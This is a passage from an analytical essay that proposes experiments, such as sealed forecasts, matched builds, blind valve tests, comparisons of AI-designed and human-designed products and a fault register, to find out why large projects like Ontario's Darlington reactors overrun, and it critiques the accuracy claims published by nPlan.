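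*Improving Planning* describes two further experiments. In the first, 52 army cadets worked in teams to plan and carry out six field exercises, three with a premortem and three with the standard military method. The teams committed fewer fouls with the premortem and took no longer. In the second, 72 people evaluated an engineering plan, and those who used a premortem did not produce significantly more reasons for failure than those who imagined the worst case. The cadets' results suggest that planners can prevent some mistakes just by thinking differently about what they already know. But a field exercise lasts minutes or hours, whereas a blind audit would have to score whether the imagined failures happened at a plant that takes years to build.

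### Sealed forecasts for current projects

One test would use a plant that isn't running yet, because no model can have memorised its outcome. Each forecaster would give a neutral party a sealed forecast with a range of costs and dates and a short ranked list of expected faults. The neutral party would open the forecasts after the plant had run for a year. Darlington is a good candidate because forecasters could submit their figures before they see OPG's revised cost and schedule. OPG expects to have those by mid-2027, according to Daily Durham's *Clarington* (2026).

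The list of faults in a forecast matters more than the total cost, because a forecaster could predict every line of a budget correctly without identifying any cause of an overrun. In OPG's *Undertaking JT4.1*, for example, the published breakdown of the Darlington budget puts C$4,743 million, or 93% of the sum for the work itself, on a single line for non-labour costs.

One reactor also cannot show whether a forecaster's probabilities are reliable. Suppose a forecaster gives 20 owners budgets, each with a stated 80% chance of being enough. About four projects should go over budget if the forecaster is right, compared with about ten if the true chance is only 50%, a difference of roughly three standard errors.

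The London company nPlan already publishes a forecast for Darlington, based on a model trained on more than 780,000 past schedules. nPlan's *AI for capital project delivery* predicts that the first reactor will start operating on 12 August 2032. That is 840 days after the April 2030 date in OPG's working plan and about 650 days after the public target of October 2030. nPlan reports that its dates were closer than OPG's to the actual dates for six of the nine milestones reached so far. If each milestone were a coin toss, nPlan would do at least that well about a quarter of the time. The forecast is also undated, so outsiders can't tell whether nPlan made it before OPG announced the delay in November 2026, a doubt that sealing forecasts in advance would remove.

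nPlan also estimates that having the commissioning team ready early would save 127 days, that securing tunnelling crews and other key trades would save 73, and that all six of the decisions it tested would save 283. By its own account, then, about two-thirds of the forecast delay would remain.

Larger tests of such systems have produced promising but incomplete results. nPlan's *Model Performance 101* (2023) describes a model trained on 70% of the company's projects and tested on the rest. Using only the original schedules, the model identified 47.9% of the projects that ran more than 30% late. But nPlan divided the projects at random, not by date, so the model could learn from projects that finished after the ones it was predicting. The document also doesn't give a false-alarm rate. The model's forecasts of project length averaged 19% above the actual length, and a model that overestimates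 every project's length will catch many delays.

nPlan now reports that its system foresaw more than 85% of the delays of over a month to individual activities, and that nine in ten of the delays it forecast occurred. If 80% of activities ran that late, a forecaster who predicted a delay every time would catch them all and be right eight times in ten. The figures are therefore hard to judge without knowing how common delays were.

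Network Rail (2020), which owns Britain's railway infrastructure, tested nPlan's system on two projects together worth over £3 billion. It concluded that early warnings could have saved up to £30 million on one of them, or at most about 1% of the combined cost. This saving is hypothetical, because it depends on what managers would have done with the warnings.

Hong Kong's government has an early-warning system for public works. According to APM's *Artificial Intelligence*, its strongest warnings of overspending were right 69% of the time, against 3% for warnings issued at random. A later version predicted the cost of the whole portfolio to within 8%, although errors on individual projects can cancel out. Oxford Global Projects' *AI in action* (2022) reports that the system needed only spending over time and a few basic facts about each project. It flagged one project because the team had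 spent only 1% of the money after 29% of the planned time. The warning was useful, but drawings, permits or bad ground could all have caused the slow start.

Sealing forecasts also prevents them from changing the result. If an owner reads about a weak pump support and strengthens it, an accurate warning will look like a false alarm. But nobody should keep a safety hazard secret, so forecasters would have to report hazards at once. Judges could score those warnings by whether the owner's engineers confirmed them.

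### Matched builds that change one institution

Projects in different countries differ in wages, rules, lenders and crews all at once. In a matched build, the owner keeps the design and site the same and changes only one institution.

Darlington's four reactors could help test the institutional explanation. OPG chose to build the first under a single agreement among the main designers, manufacturers and builders (OPG, 2026). It could use the same agreement for some of the later reactors and conventional contracts for the others. But later reactors may be cheaper simply because the builders have had practice, so one site would not be enough to isolate the effect of the contracts.

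Suppose two sites each build two reactors. The first site builds its first reactor under the joint agreement and its second under a conventional contract. The second site uses the opposite order. Practice saves $1 billion on every second reactor, and the joint agreement saves $400 million. The second reactor therefore costs $600 million less than the first at the first site, and $1.4 billion less at the second site. Half the difference between those two savings is $400 million, which is the effect of the agreement. The calculation works only if crews at both sites learn equally fast, and a single broken pump could hide the effect. With so few reactors, only a very large difference would be convincing.

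Finance terms are easier to vary. For Darlington, the Government of Canada lists public investment of up to C$3 billion and a refundable tax credit worth 15% of eligible capital costs. The interest saved by a cheaper loan can be calculated, but finding out whether the loan changes how people build would take an experiment. Owners under less financial pressure might finish drawings and run tests that they would otherwise cancel, or they might tolerate delay because it costs them less.

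The licensing route is the hardest to vary, because a regulator can't easily apply different safety rules to identical reactors. Researchers could start with parts instead. A factory could make 600 identical valves, half with full nuclear paperwork and half with ordinary industrial quality control. Its staff shouldn't know in advance which valves will get the paperwork, or they may take more care with them. A laboratory could then test all the valves without knowing which were which. If 5% of the nuclear-grade valves and 10% of the others were defective, the difference would be about 2.3 standard errors. Equal defect rates and a large price gap would be strong evidence that the paperwork adds cost without improving the valves.

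### First articles designed by AI

AI and human teams would each design a new product to the same specification. The same factory would build the first working example of each design, called a first article. Operators who didn't know which kind of team had designed which would record every fault in the first year.

The two factory machines had 22 surprises between them, or 11 each. If an AI prevented 45% of these, its machines would have about six each. Over five pairs of machines, the human designs would have 55 surprises and the AI designs 30, a difference of about 2.7 standard errors if surprises occur independently. They probably don't, and if one bad decision often causes several, so that the variance is three times as large, the test would need about 15 pairs to reach the same 2.7 standard errors.

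Computer chips may be the quickest place to start. AI-designed chips such as Redwood have not yet been manufactured. In the 2026 industry survey, only 5% of respondents reported first-silicon success. At that rate, five or more of 20 new chips would succeed by chance only about once in 400 trials. Because the survey covers many kinds of chips, a fair comparison would still need human teams designing equally difficult ones.

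The AI could also win by avoiding anything new, so both teams should have to use the same unproven component and meet the same performance target.

The designers being compared should have the same budget for tests. A further group of AI designers could work without any tests. Comparing the faults in their machines with those in the machines of the AI designers who could run tests would be the most direct measure of how far intelligence can replace experiments in engineering. If the machines designed without tests had no more faults, reasoning from existing knowledge was enough. If they had many more, the tests had supplied facts that reasoning could not.

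### A register of when each fact became knowable

A fault register would record when each fault appeared, when the fact behind it could first have been known, who knew that fact and what they did with it. The entry for the yellow circuit boards would show that the factory's staff knew and that the designers had not asked them. The entry for a physical surprise would list the test that first revealed the fact and any cheaper test that could have revealed it.

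Staff would have to record each fault as soon as it appeared, before it seemed obvious in hindsight, and attach evidence such as a dated email or test report. The register should also include each fault's estimated cost. If one broken pump accounts for 40% of the losses, classifying it correctly matters more than classifying a hundred loose bolts.

Industry already collects some of this information. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Ontario Power Generation draws on more than 7,000 lessons from refurbishing its older reactors at Darlington. Researchers could randomly sample a few hundred of these lessons and try to establish who knew what, and when.

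Public databases concentrate on accidents, and how serious an event must be to qualify greatly affects how many they include. Bellamy (2018) describes a Dutch database that records the sequence of events and safety barriers in each accident. It holds 330 major-hazard accidents from 2004 to 2018 in which a dangerous substance escaped, and only about 10% were reportable to the European Union's register. A database of construction faults that included only the most serious would likewise lose most of the evidence.

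Companies have reason to keep such records private, because an entry showing that a manager knew about a fault could help the other side in a lawsuit. An independent body could hold the register and release it only after contract disputes have ended. The register should also include faults that staff caught in time, or it will make engineers look worse at prediction than they are.

A register of warnings could help to separate cognitive from institutional causes only if it included the officials' replies, because officials who know of a risk may fail to act on it for either reason. At Crossrail, a new railway under London that opened years late, the engineering firm Jacobs was the independent reviewer. The London Assembly found that the authorities did not act sufficiently on the risks of delay that Jacobs raised, and listened instead to the project executives' more positive messages. The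 cause was cognitive if the officials believed the executives, and institutional if they had doubts but had too much to lose by announcing a delay.
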